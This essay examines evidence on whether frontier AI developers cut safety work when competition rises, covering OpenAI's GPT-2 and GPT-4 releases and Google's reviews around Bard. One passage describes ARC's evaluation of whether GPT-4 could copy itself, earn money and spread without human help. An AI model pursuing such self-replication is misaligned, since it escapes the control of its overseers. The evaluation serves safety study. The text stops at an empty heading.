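# Do AI developers spend less on safety when they fall behind? The evidence, 2019–2026

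## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

A few companies, known as frontier developers, train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Meta, which owns Facebook; and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. All four employ people to prevent harm from their models, check models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before release, and have published policies on which abilities call for which protections. For most of the period since 2019, the companies could largely choose how much of this work to do.

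Many people who write about AI policy assume that how much a developer spends on safety depends on competition. They argue that a developer can test for longer or hold a model back if its lead is large enough to survive a delay of some months, and that it will do less of both if it trails or meets a new rival. If they are right, that is a reason to help a careful company stay ahead, to worry about new entrants, or to want one rule that binds every developer. The record of how companies have behaved since 2019 is long enough to check the claim against.

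### Three different claims

"Competition reduces safety" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence at all for another.

The *shrinking-lead claim* is that a given developer does less on safety when its lead shrinks than it did before. Evidence for it would be a dated sequence in which a rival catches up and, in the following months, the company shortens its tests, moves people off safety work or drops a planned delay. The evidence is much stronger if the company later regains its lead and restores what it cut, since few other causes would come and go on the same schedule. Cuts that a company made while comfortably ahead count against the claim, and so does a company that loses first place but keeps testing for as long as before. Companies hear about rivals' models before the public does, so a cut made a year before a rival's launch is a counterexample,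 but one made a few weeks before counts only weakly against the claim.

The *laggard claim* is that, at any one moment, companies that trail do less on safety than companies that lead. If it is right, a ranking by safety effort should resemble a ranking by competitive position, and should change when the positions change. If one company were the most careful whether it was first or third, its founders, culture or customers would explain its caution better than its rank. However, a developer that holds a finished model back for six months of testing looks, on any public ranking, six months further behind than it really is. Caution can therefore cause a low rank, which could hide a real tendency of laggards to do less on safety.

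According to the *new-entrant claim*, the arrival of a developer that nobody had counted as a rival makes everyone do less on safety. To support this claim, several established companies would have to cut back at about the same time, preferably including some whose rank did not change. It would count against the claim if they reacted in opposite directions or if only one reacted. A careless entrant lowers the industry's average even if no established company changes anything, so a lower average alone would not support the claim. A practical advantage in testing this claim is that established companies do not choose when an entrant arrives.

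All of these are claims that competition causes a company to do less than it would have done with weaker competition. Nobody observes what it would have done, so a before-and-after comparison is only a start. Researchers also have to rule out other causes that changed at the same time (confounders) by looking at companies and industries where those causes differ.

### What counts as safety investment

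Safety investment here means the staff, computing power, money and testing time that a developer devotes to preventing harm from its models, plus the revenue it forgoes to do so. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) similarly describes responsible development as including testing during development, studying social effects before release, and being willing to delay or abandon a system. Delaying or abandoning a system may be the most expensive of these measures, but neither ever appears as a line in a budget.

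Outsiders cannot see most of this spending, but they can see four weak signs of it: staff, testing time, release delay and research output. Staff covers how many people work on safety, who leads them and who leaves. Staff numbers are easy to misread because a company can dissolve a team and move its members to other teams, which may or may not end their work. Testing time is how long testers have access to a finished model before its release. It can fall because a company is in a hurry, but also because software now does in an afternoon what used to take people a week. Release delay is how long a company withholds a model that it could have sold. The motive for a delay is hard to judge, since companies also delay models that are unfinished or too costly to run. Research output means published safety papers and system cards, in which developers report a model's tests and safeguards. A company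 that publishes less may be doing less safety work, or it may have become more secretive.

A written safety policy is a different sort of evidence, because it is a promise about future investment and costs the developer little until a model triggers its requirements.

The claim also depends on whether "less" means a smaller amount of safety investment or a smaller safety share, which is safety investment as a fraction of the developer's total effort. If a company grows from 200 employees to 1,200 over some years while its safety staff grows from 20 to 60, the number of safety staff has tripled but the safety share has fallen from 10% to 5%. A spokesperson could truthfully announce that the company had never invested so much in safety, and a departing employee who complained that safety was losing out would also be right.

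| | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 200 | 1,200 | 6 times as many |
| Safety staff | 20 | 60 | 3 times as many |
| Safety share | 10% | 5% | Half |

Which figure matters depends on what the safety staff do. The absolute number of researchers is the better guide for problems that need solving once, such as finding a reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its testers. The share is the better guide when the work grows with the business, because every new model and product needs its own tests. If 60 people must check ten times as many releases, they have less time for each.

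The distinction between amount and share matters because total spending has grown so fast. According to *Leading AI companies*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. In 2023 it spent $433 million. If its computing budget for safety had grown fiftyfold in that time, safety's share would still have fallen by almost half. Competition tends to raise total spending, so it can easily increase the amount spent on safety while reducing its share. A study that reports only one of the two can therefore support or contradict the claim depending on which it reports. Companies seldom publish both, which matters most when comparing one company with another.

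### Why theory does not settle the matter

Economic models give reasons for expecting less safety under competition and reasons for expecting more.

Askell and colleagues, who all gave OpenAI as their affiliation, argue that if coming first is worth more than coming second, having rivals makes speed more valuable. Time and money spent on safety can't be spent on speed. A company that trims its safety work improves its own chance of winning and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to trim theirs. A footnote makes almost exactly the shrinking-lead claim: the larger the front-runner's lead over second place, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. The argument depends on an advantage in being first, and they concede that there may be none, because a later company can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also ask why drug companies, which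 care about speed too, do not race to the bottom, and answer that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gets a similar result by adding a shared danger. A catastrophe at any laboratory would ruin all of them, but only one wins the commercial prize. Each laboratory therefore gets all the benefit of its own speed but counts only part of the risk, and it races harder as the number of rivals grows. In Gan's illustrative numbers, a laboratory with one rival puts 11% of its computing power into making models more capable, and a laboratory with two rivals puts in 50%. Because the model holds safety effort fixed, it predicts faster development and less delay but can't predict whether companies will cut safety staff. The result also depends on how the risks combine. If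 each extra laboratory adds its own fixed amount of risk, more rivals don't necessarily make each one faster, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

Competition can increase investment in safety when customers pay for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers one company that supplies a model and several competing businesses that build products on it, such as travel agencies with chatbots. Accidents cost these businesses money, so a business that has fewer of them can take sales from the others. As a result, the businesses invest more in safety than would be best for the industry's joint profit. If their products are already close substitutes, making them more alike raises this investment further. However, frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic most resemble the supplier, which may invest too little because it collects only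 part of the benefit. Stronger competition can also reduce total safety investment by lowering the profits that fund it. The paper does not consider catastrophic risks.

This last restriction probably explains much of the disagreement. Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that frequent small failures, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy, annoy customers and slow adoption, so a company that fixes them gains an advantage. A rare and uncertain catastrophe has no such effect on this year's sales. Competition could therefore lead the same company to spend more on preventing small failures and less on preventing catastrophes. A count of "safety staff" that combines people who make the product reliable with people who study catastrophic risks would miss both changes.

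### Who led, and by how much

Competitive position means how far a developer is ahead of or behind its rivals in model capability, users or revenue. Since 2024, the company leading on one of these measures has often been behind on another.

The most useful public measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines more than 50 standard tests (benchmarks) into one score per model. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126, and its GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. Dividing a gap between scores by these rates converts it into time. One point corresponded to about two months before September 2024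 and has corresponded to a little under one month since.

Revenue works as a second measure only for OpenAI and Anthropic, since Google and Meta fund their AI largely from advertising. OpenAI led for years. By Trout's figures, its revenue was about $200 million in 2022 and $3.7 billion in 2024, and Epoch AI (2026) shows Anthropic starting 2024 far below it. From there Anthropic grew about tenfold a year against OpenAI's 3.4-fold, and Epoch AI projected that the two would meet in mid-2026. Anthropic had already passed OpenAI by spring 2026, when, according to the SaaStr trade blog post *Anthropic Just Passed OpenAI in Revenue*, its revenue was running at $30 billion a year against OpenAI's $24 billion ($2 billion a month).

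| Period | Highest index score | Gap to the best model from another company | More revenue, OpenAI or Anthropic | Same leader on both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 – Feb 2023 | No scores | – | OpenAI | Unknown |
| Mar 2023 – Feb 2024 | OpenAI | 11 points in May 2023, 5 by August (10 months or more) | OpenAI | Yes |
| Feb – Sep 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Anthropic | 0.3 to 2.3 points (under 1 to 5 months) | OpenAI | **No**, while Anthropic was first |
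| Sep 2024 – Mar 2025 | OpenAI | 7.5 points in December, 0.9 by late February (6 months, then under 1) | OpenAI | Yes |
| Late Mar – mid-Apr 2025 | Google | 2.0 points (under 2 months) | OpenAI | **No** |
| Apr – Nov 2025 | OpenAI | 0.6 to 3.4 points (up to 3 months) | OpenAI | Yes |
| Nov – Dec 2025 | Google | 2.8 points (over 2 months) | OpenAI | **No** |
| Dec 2025 – Jun 2026 | OpenAI | 1.2 to 5.8 points (1 to 5 months) | OpenAI, then Anthropic from spring | **No**, from spring 2026 |
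| Jun – Aug 2026 | Anthropic | 0.8 points (under 1 month) | Anthropic | Yes |
| Late 2026 | About three more changes | – | Anthropic (September) | **Not throughout** |

The last row is based on an inference. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes of first place between companies in a later version of the index, nine of which had happened by June 2026.

Many of these leads are too small to be meaningful, because the scores carry a 90% uncertainty interval of roughly three points either way. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026, its interval overlapped almost entirely with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which Epoch AI had put ahead in an earlier scoring. Only OpenAI has led by enough that the intervals did not overlap, which happened in the first months of GPT-4, in the winter of 2024–25, in the autumn of 2025 and in the spring of 2026. Revenue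 figures are also not directly comparable. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reports that Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own portion of some of them. The headline figures in September 2026 were $65 billion a year for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI's method would reduce Anthropic's figure by perhaps 6–10%, which would still leave Anthropic ahead.

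How long the leads lasted matters more for the shrinking-lead claim than who held them. GPT-4 was first for 352 days. The next longest leader, OpenAI's o1, was first for 98 days, and the 17 models that have led since GPT-4 stayed first for a median of about seven weeks. If a comfortable lead is one that would survive a delay of several months, then since 2023 only OpenAI has clearly had one, and only once. There are no public scores for earlier years, but Epoch thinks, based on provisional estimates, that earlier models are unlikely to have led for as long. The clearest test of what happens when a company loses a comfortable lead is therefore a single case. Even in that case, OpenAI could not know in March 2023 that its lead would last almost a year. Executives act on what they believe about their rivals' unreleased models, so what they said and wrote at the time is also evidence about competitive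 position.

Google and Meta are the best test cases for the laggard claim. Google's PaLM 2 was about 11 points below GPT-4 when it came out in May 2023, but Google was in first place less than two years later. Meta's Llama 3.1 was within about a point of first place in July 2024, but Llama 4 was almost 12 points, or about ten months, behind in April 2025. A year later, Meta had cut the gap to six points with Muse Spark.

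New entrants are harder to date, because whether a company counts as a rival depends on the measure. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, three points behind o1, and Elon Musk's xAI came within a point of first place that July. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind the American frontier since 2023, and that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. An American company worried about its technical lead therefore had much more reason to react to DeepSeek than one concerned mainly with sales. If a company concerned mainly with sales changed nothing about its safety work, that would be weak evidence against the new-entrant claim.

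## OpenAI's release decisions from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 2019–2023

OpenAI had fewer close rivals between 2019 and early 2023 than any frontier developer has had since. If a lead makes a company more careful, the effect should be easiest to find in OpenAI's releases from those years. Two of them look careful, since OpenAI took almost nine months to publish the full GPT-2 model and released GPT-4 about seven months after finishing its training. But during those seven months it also launched ChatGPT, reportedly in a two-week rush to get ahead of competitors.

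### GPT-2's staged release

GPT-2 was a language model that wrote plausible paragraphs by predicting one word after another. OpenAI announced it in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) but published only a small version, with 8% of the full model's parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The company feared people would use the full version to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. OpenAI knew other researchers could rebuild the model, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what should be published.

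In May 2019 OpenAI replaced this refusal with a staged release, publishing larger and larger versions and studying the effects of each. It also gave selected partners early access to the larger versions. OpenAI released the full model on November 5, as the AI news site Synced (2019) reported that day.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full model | OpenAI's grounds for releasing it |
|---|---|---|---|
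| February 14 | 124 million | 8% | Lets researchers experiment at lower risk |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | 50% | No malicious use found, several beneficial uses |
| November 5 | 1,558 million | 100% | No strong evidence of misuse, and text only slightly more convincing than the August version's |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, so both sets of figures are in circulation.)

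The wait gave researchers time to study how GPT-2 could be misused. In August OpenAI reported a Cornell University experiment in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for genuine *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked some of the samples. Software for detecting machine-written text was right about 90–95% of the time, but OpenAI thought a usable detector would need 99.9% or more. At 95% accuracy, a website that screened a million articles would misjudge about 50,000. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported that readers gave the model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version half its size. OpenAI had seen people discuss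 using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no actual cases.

Critics thought that OpenAI had overstated the danger. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate who had recreated the model, argued that withholding it slowed research on countermeasures more than it prevented copying, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for recognizing their own output. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release was of little use for a model so easy to replicate but might be valuable as a precedent. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had staged the release of a similar model, questioned the fanfare. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, replied that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. That defense hardly depends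 on whether GPT-2 was dangerous. The lack of misuse supports the critics only somewhat, because OpenAI itself had released only the smaller versions by then and acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

Rivals caught up during the nine months of GPT-2's staged release. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large. By November, others had released larger models too, but OpenAI kept to its schedule because it wanted a complete example of a staged release. A company that becomes less cautious when its lead shrinks would have released the full model sooner. However, OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, so it gave up almost no revenue by waiting, and its researchers could use the full model throughout. GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence about what a company does when caution is expensive.

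Rivals influenced the May release because withholding a model protects fewer people once others can build it, not because OpenAI was racing them. Even a developer with no interest in winning would have had a reason to publish. The release can therefore look like either a concession to competition or a sensible update.

Staged release also depends on the developer keeping control of the model until the full release. When Stability AI tried it with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, the full model leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

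Staff departures complicate any comparison between the GPT-2 release and OpenAI's later conduct. Three of the seven people who signed the GPT-2 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Clark, left to found Anthropic before OpenAI trained GPT-4. If OpenAI became less careful after 2019, the cause could be these departures as well as competitors catching up.

### What filled GPT-4's seven months

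OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on March 14, 2023. According to the system card in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company began recruiting outside testers that August. It asked more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, disinformation, law and healthcare to look for ways to make the model do harm. OpenAI acknowledged that most had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its choice of testers probably favored risks that AI companies and academics already worried about.

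One tester connected GPT-4 to a chemical database, a literature search and a purchasing tool, and used it to find compounds for sale that were similar to a harmless leukemia drug. The same method might find substitutes for a dangerous chemical. Cybersecurity experts found the model good at drafting phishing emails but poor at writing code to exploit the flaws it identified. OpenAI used such findings to train the model to refuse forbidden requests. By OpenAI's own measure, the released version complied with them 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

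In the most novel test, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, examined whether GPT-4 could survive and spread without human help. ARC put the model in a simple program that could run code and hand tasks to copies of itself, then investigated whether such a program, given a little money and a cloud computing account, could earn more money and set up further copies. The model was ineffective in these preliminary experiments.

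But ARC never had the version that OpenAI released. It tested earlier versions and could not train them further for the task. The final version was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts, both of which mattered for the abilities ARC was testing. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to repeat the work on the final model before anyone could judge that model reliably. OpenAI's own staff ran adversarial tests on the launch version on March 10, four days before release, after testing several similar versions. Measured by how long testers had the finished model before the public did, GPT-4's testing time was far shorter than seven months, and ARC's was zero. Later models with only days of outside testing may therefore compare less badly with GPT-4 than the usual seven-month figure suggests.

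OpenAI has also given two figures for the length of its safety work on GPT-4. The launch post mentioned six months of work on aligning the model, or making it behave as its developers intend, and the programmer Simon Willison quoted that figure on launch day. The system card published with the model gave eight months for "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration", but the current version gives six. Six months before the release was mid-September 2022, after training had ended, while eight months before was mid-July, when training was still under way. According to a footnote in the current version, some safety work began earlier, including tests of partly trained copies of the model. This probably explains the difference, in which case the eight months include work done during training, which did not delay the release.

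### The forecast about racing

In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI wrote that it was concerned that "racing dynamics" could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and speed up AI development. It called these risks "acceleration risk" and said they were one reason it spent six months on safety work before launching the model.

To study the risk of acceleration, OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions to predict how changes to the release's timing, publicity and commercial terms would affect measurable signs of acceleration. They predicted that delaying GPT-4 by a further six months would reduce acceleration, and so would a quieter launch than GPT-3's. OpenAI added that it had learned from recent releases that a quiet launch can achieve little when a model offers new and accessible abilities. It was probably thinking of ChatGPT, which it had presented as a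 modest research preview. A separate analysis concluded that GPT-4's main international effect would be to increase demand for competing products in other countries.

OpenAI did not wait the additional six months. The system card does not include a reason for this decision or the size of the predicted reduction, so outsiders can't tell how large a benefit OpenAI gave up.

The standard argument, which Askell and colleagues set out in 2019, is that a leader is far enough ahead to wait. The passage suggests that a leader also has a reason to wait, because its launch would show rivals what is possible and provoke them to hurry. A launch by a company in third place would have much less of this effect.

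When OpenAI began selling access to GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware and training methods, citing both competition and safety. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, reports that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, named competition as the main reason. In 2019, by contrast, OpenAI had held back GPT-2 and explained its safety concerns at length.

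### ChatGPT and the Bing test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, while outside experts were still testing GPT-4. Kevin Roose reported in the *New York Times* in February 2023 that the company had planned to launch GPT-4 and some chatbots in early 2023, but in mid-November executives told surprised staff to release a chatbot within about two weeks. According to Roose's sources, some executives feared that a rival would release a chatbot first, and they thought they could use an older model to collect feedback for improving GPT-4. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2023 that the rumored rival was Anthropic, which had a chatbot by then but was holding it back.

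If these accounts are right, OpenAI brought a launch forward because of what it believed about a competitor. They are the best evidence from the period that competition changed a release decision at OpenAI, but they rely largely on unnamed insiders, and neither shows that OpenAI cancelled a safety test. The company presumably saw no need for months of new tests because ChatGPT ran on a version of GPT-3.5, a model its business customers were already using widely. OpenAI also wanted feedback from users, and Ryan Lowe, who co-led its alignment team, told Kahn that the company had used feedback from ChatGPT's users to refine GPT-4.

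Still, the safety of a product depends on more than the model inside it. As a free chatbot with a simple interface, ChatGPT reached far more people than GPT-3.5 had before, and its success alarmed Google into speeding up its own releases. The GPT-4 system card treats provoking a race as a risk in itself, and by that standard ChatGPT's launch may have been more consequential than GPT-4's. There is no sign that OpenAI asked forecasters about ChatGPT's launch beforehand.

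The second exception to this record of caution is a test run by Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. A joint safety board of the two companies was supposed to approve major deployments of OpenAI's models. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who had worked on the acceleration forecast, told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022 without waiting for the board's approval. A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. The company later confirmed that Bing had run a small test with an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

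Microsoft was far behind Google in search when it skipped a review before giving users access to a partner's powerful new model. This looks more like evidence that companies spend less on safety when they fall behind than evidence about OpenAI's lead. But nobody has published evidence of why Microsoft skipped the review. The first denial suggests that parts of the company did not know what the test contained. If so, poor internal controls might explain the skipped review as well as haste does.

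### Lead, novelty or product work?

Much of GPT-4's seven-month wait, often cited as an example of what a developer does when it has time, went into work that any company would have had to do. After its main training, a language model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. OpenAI wrote in its launch post that GPT-4 in this state needed careful prompting "to even know that it should answer the questions". The company fixed this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes it more likely to give the kinds they prefer. OpenAI used the same method to make the model refuse dangerous requests. Lowe told Kahn that OpenAI had spent about six months after the main training making GPT-4 both safer and easier to use. These appear to be the same six months that the system card describes as safety work.

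Computing capacity may also have mattered. OpenAI expected a severe shortage of it at launch and limited how much paying subscribers could use GPT-4, so an earlier release might have reached fewer customers.

However, not all of the seven months before the release went to product work. OpenAI's staff were already using GPT-4 for programming, sales and customer support. If the early version in the Indian test was good enough for Bing users in 2022, OpenAI could perhaps have sold something by the end of that year, at least ten weeks before it did. This is a rough inference from a small test, but it gives some idea of how much of the delay could have been a real sacrifice. Even so, the public got access to GPT-4 in February, a month before its release, when Microsoft put it into a new version of Bing.

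OpenAI examined GPT-4 for longer than ChatGPT, and the novelty of GPT-4's abilities explains this better than competitive position does. OpenAI worked on both releases in the same months and faced the same rivals, but nobody outside the company had seen what GPT-4 could do. Some of the tests were also new, and ARC and the other experts had to work out what to look for.

By March 2023, OpenAI knew it was well ahead of every published competitor. GPT-4 answered 86.4% of questions correctly on a widely used exam covering 57 subjects, while the best rival language model tested in a similar way scored 70.7%. But in November 2022, OpenAI's executives had reportedly feared that others were about to overtake them with a chatbot, and GPT-4 still came out roughly when they had planned. That counts against the idea that OpenAI took its time only because it felt secure in its lead. However, ChatGPT's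 success may have removed the pressure, since a company with the world's most popular chatbot had less need to rush out a better one.

OpenAI's lead and the novelty of its model were both at their greatest with GPT-4, so we can't tell which explains the seven months of testing. When OpenAI shortened its testing from 2024 on, it had lost its lead, but many of the tests had also become routine.

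## Google's safety reviews before and after ChatGPT

ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 was the closest thing the AI industry has had to a sudden competitive shock. Google did not choose the date, and it had already kept its own chatbot from the public for more than two years. It released a chatbot less than four months after ChatGPT's launch. If nothing else had changed in those months, the difference between Google's safety reviews before and after the launch would measure the effect of a new competitor.

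### The chatbot Google kept back

The fullest account of Meena, a Google chatbot, is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Fox Business republished as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Daniel De Freitas, a Google engineer, began Meena as a side project around 2018. When Google published a paper on it in 2020, the team wanted to give outsiders at least limited access, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leaders refused. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until that year, said they thought Meena fell short of the company's AI principles on safety and fairness.

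The team then made the model larger and renamed it LaMDA. Google showed prerecorded conversations with LaMDA at its annual conference in May 2021, but executives would not approve a public demo. De Freitas and his colleague Noam Shazeer left that year to found a chatbot company. Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who believed that LaMDA was sentient, said the company dropped the idea because his conclusions were causing controversy inside Google.

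Besides safety, executives worried about Google's reputation and about search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, the head of AI, told a staff meeting soon after ChatGPT's launch that Google ran much more "reputational risk" than a startup if it gave people wrong information.

Google later defended the delay in an antitrust trial. Prabhakar Raghavan, its head of search, testified that releasing the technology had not yet seemed responsible because it could give false or toxic answers. The Justice Department replied that Google had been far ahead and had held back to protect its search monopoly, according to Alba and Nylen's *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (2023). Each side had a reason to slant its account, since the department needed to show harm to consumers and a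 company accused of monopoly would rather look cautious than dominant. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who had left Google in 2022, took the government's view in a Washington Post article, *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* (2023). He said Google had been unwilling to undermine its existing business until a real threat appeared, though he was launching a competing chatbot that same week.

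The Justice Department cited Google's speed after ChatGPT as proof of its theory that Google had held back to protect its search monopoly. But a company guarding its search revenue would stop waiting once a rival threatened that revenue anyway, and a sincerely cautious company would also move faster if it felt pressure to keep up. Competition reduced safety investment only in the second case, because a delay meant to protect a monopoly was never safety investment. Google's internal safety reviews are more informative than its speed, because a company with no safety doubts would not have needed to lower its safety standards to launch.

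### The Ethical AI dismissals

Google had already weakened some of its safety work while it faced little pressure from rivals. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led its Ethical AI team, which studied bias and other harms. In 2020 Google blocked them from publishing a paper warning that large language models could produce abusive or discriminatory text, according to an April 2023 New York Times article that Communications Today reprinted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Gebru left that December and Mitchell the following February. Gebru said Google had fired her for refusing to retract the paper and for complaining about it to colleagues. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. It accused Mitchell of breaking its code of conduct by saving work emails to a personal account.

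More than a dozen current and former employees described the dismissals to Bloomberg as a turning point (*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, Insurance Journal, 2023). In a later dispute, in January 2022, Google refused to let another researcher, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, publish a paper on the privacy and security weaknesses of the largest models. He published it through his university instead and resigned a year later.

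Google dismissed Gebru and Mitchell 21 to 24 months before ChatGPT appeared, far too early to be reacting to it. The case therefore does not fit the simple claim that companies neglect safety because rivals force them to. Commercial ambition might explain it, since a company can want to silence critics of a product that has no competitor. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, suggested this explanation when Google presented LaMDA at a conference five months after Gebru's departure. She argued that such announcements take months to prepare, so the plan must already have existed when Google dismissed Gebru. Part of this argument is weakened by the Wall Street Journal's sources, who said researchers had prepared the LaMDA demonstration only days before the conference.

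The dismissals also show that staff numbers are a poor measure of safety investment. In May 2021 Google promised to double the size of its AI ethics group. Keeping that promise would have enlarged the group even though its members had less freedom to publish unwelcome findings. One former employee told Bloomberg that managers discouraged work on fairness so persistently that it affected the employee's performance review.

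### "Code red"

In December 2022 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, declared a "code red" and told teams to put AI into products quickly. The New York Times reported the details in January 2023, in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin* (2023). The article relied on two people who knew about the plans and on an internal slide presentation, which listed more than 20 new products for the year. The presentation also described a "Green Lane", a faster route through the reviews that checked whether AI products were fair and ethical. Product teams would do some reviews themselves, and Google would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take.

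A faster review is not always a weaker one. One former employee told Bloomberg that before the code red, Google's own engineers had trouble getting access to its best models, and Nemade thought pressure from OpenAI had brought some positive changes. But a company document written at the time referred to recalibrating the acceptable level of risk, which changes the standard itself. This document is stronger evidence than employees' later recollections.

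In April 2023, two more reports described how the new approach affected Bard, the chatbot that Google built partly on LaMDA's technology. The New York Times interviewed 15 current and former employees of Google and Microsoft, and Bloomberg interviewed 18 current and former Google workers. Both also saw internal documents. Most of the sources were anonymous, and some may have spoken to both outlets, so the reports may not be fully independent.

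Google scored its products for readiness in several areas before launch. In December, according to Bloomberg, Jen Gennai, who led the team that applied the company's AI principles, told the team that some compromises might be necessary. Products would still need 100% on child safety, but on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, 80% or 85% might be enough instead of the previous 99%. Gennai was making a suggestion in a meeting, and the reports do not explain how Google calculated the scores. The Washington Post's sources confirmed, however, that Google had lowered its standards for releasing experimental tools to small groups and had written new measures of fairness.

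Around the same time, Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told the executives on its technology review council to fast-track AI projects. In a recording that the New York Times reviewed, Gennai described Walker's message as "This is the company priority". Some executives answered that they would maintain safety standards.

When Google asked employees to try Bard, one called it "a pathological liar". Another found that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash. In February 2023 an employee begged the company not to launch, in a message that nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed. In March two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the release. Two people familiar with the process told the New York Times that Gennai removed their recommendation from the risk assessment and played down the dangers. Google released Bard to some users on March 21.

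Gennai gave a different account of the edits. She told the New York Times that the reviewers were not supposed to judge whether Bard should launch, because it was an experiment, and that she had corrected mistakes and added further risks. She told Bloomberg that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. She did not dispute that the reviewers opposed the launch or that she changed their document. The reviewers may not have lost much formal power, since executives had also made the final decision about Meena. Executives refused a limited release of Meena in 2020 on safety grounds, but approved one for Bard in 2023 over the reviewers' objections.

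Bloomberg's sources said managers had told ethics staff not to get in the way of new AI tools. Most ethics reviews were voluntary, except those of research papers, cloud deals and sensitive subjects such as children and biometrics. The responsible AI team lost at least three people, including its head of governance, when the company cut about 12,000 jobs in January 2023. A Google spokesman, Brian Gabriel, replied that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in the teams working on it. He told the Washington Post that Google had carried out hundreds of reviews since 2018 and continued to apply the same process to AI products. Some employees agreed that the checks were sufficient and thought Bard was safer than its competitors. One described the roughly 20 policy priorities for Bard as "reasonably clear and relatively robust."

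### News as well as competition

ChatGPT gave Google a rival, but it also showed that millions of people would happily use a chatbot that made things up. Google's leaders had expected mistakes to ruin the company's reputation, and they now decided that the public might forgive errors in a product labeled an experiment, according to Bloomberg's sources. Google told the Wall Street Journal that it often reassessed the conditions for a release, and that people's excitement was a reason to offer Bard to testers before it was perfect. A company with no fear of losing customers might have drawn the same conclusion from ChatGPT's popularity.

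This explanation accounts better for Google's decision to launch than for the way it launched. New information about public tolerance is a reason to reconsider reputational risk, but it is little reason to finish within weeks or to overrule reviewers who worried that users would get hurt. Employees and executives said Google was hurrying in response to OpenAI and Microsoft. The timing supports them, since Google announced Bard the day before Microsoft's event for its new Bing chatbot.

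Microsoft's conduct supports the new-entrant claim less than it seems to. Microsoft also released a chatbot over the objections of ethics staff, and in March 2023 it laid off what remained of one of its largest ethics teams, though it said hundreds of other employees still worked on ethics. But Microsoft was OpenAI's partner, and it had started breaking up that team in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Its chief executive had been pushing every product team to adopt AI since that summer, when he saw OpenAI's newest model. ChatGPT can't have caused those earlier decisions, although the chance to overtake Google in search may have.

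### The merger and the limits on publishing

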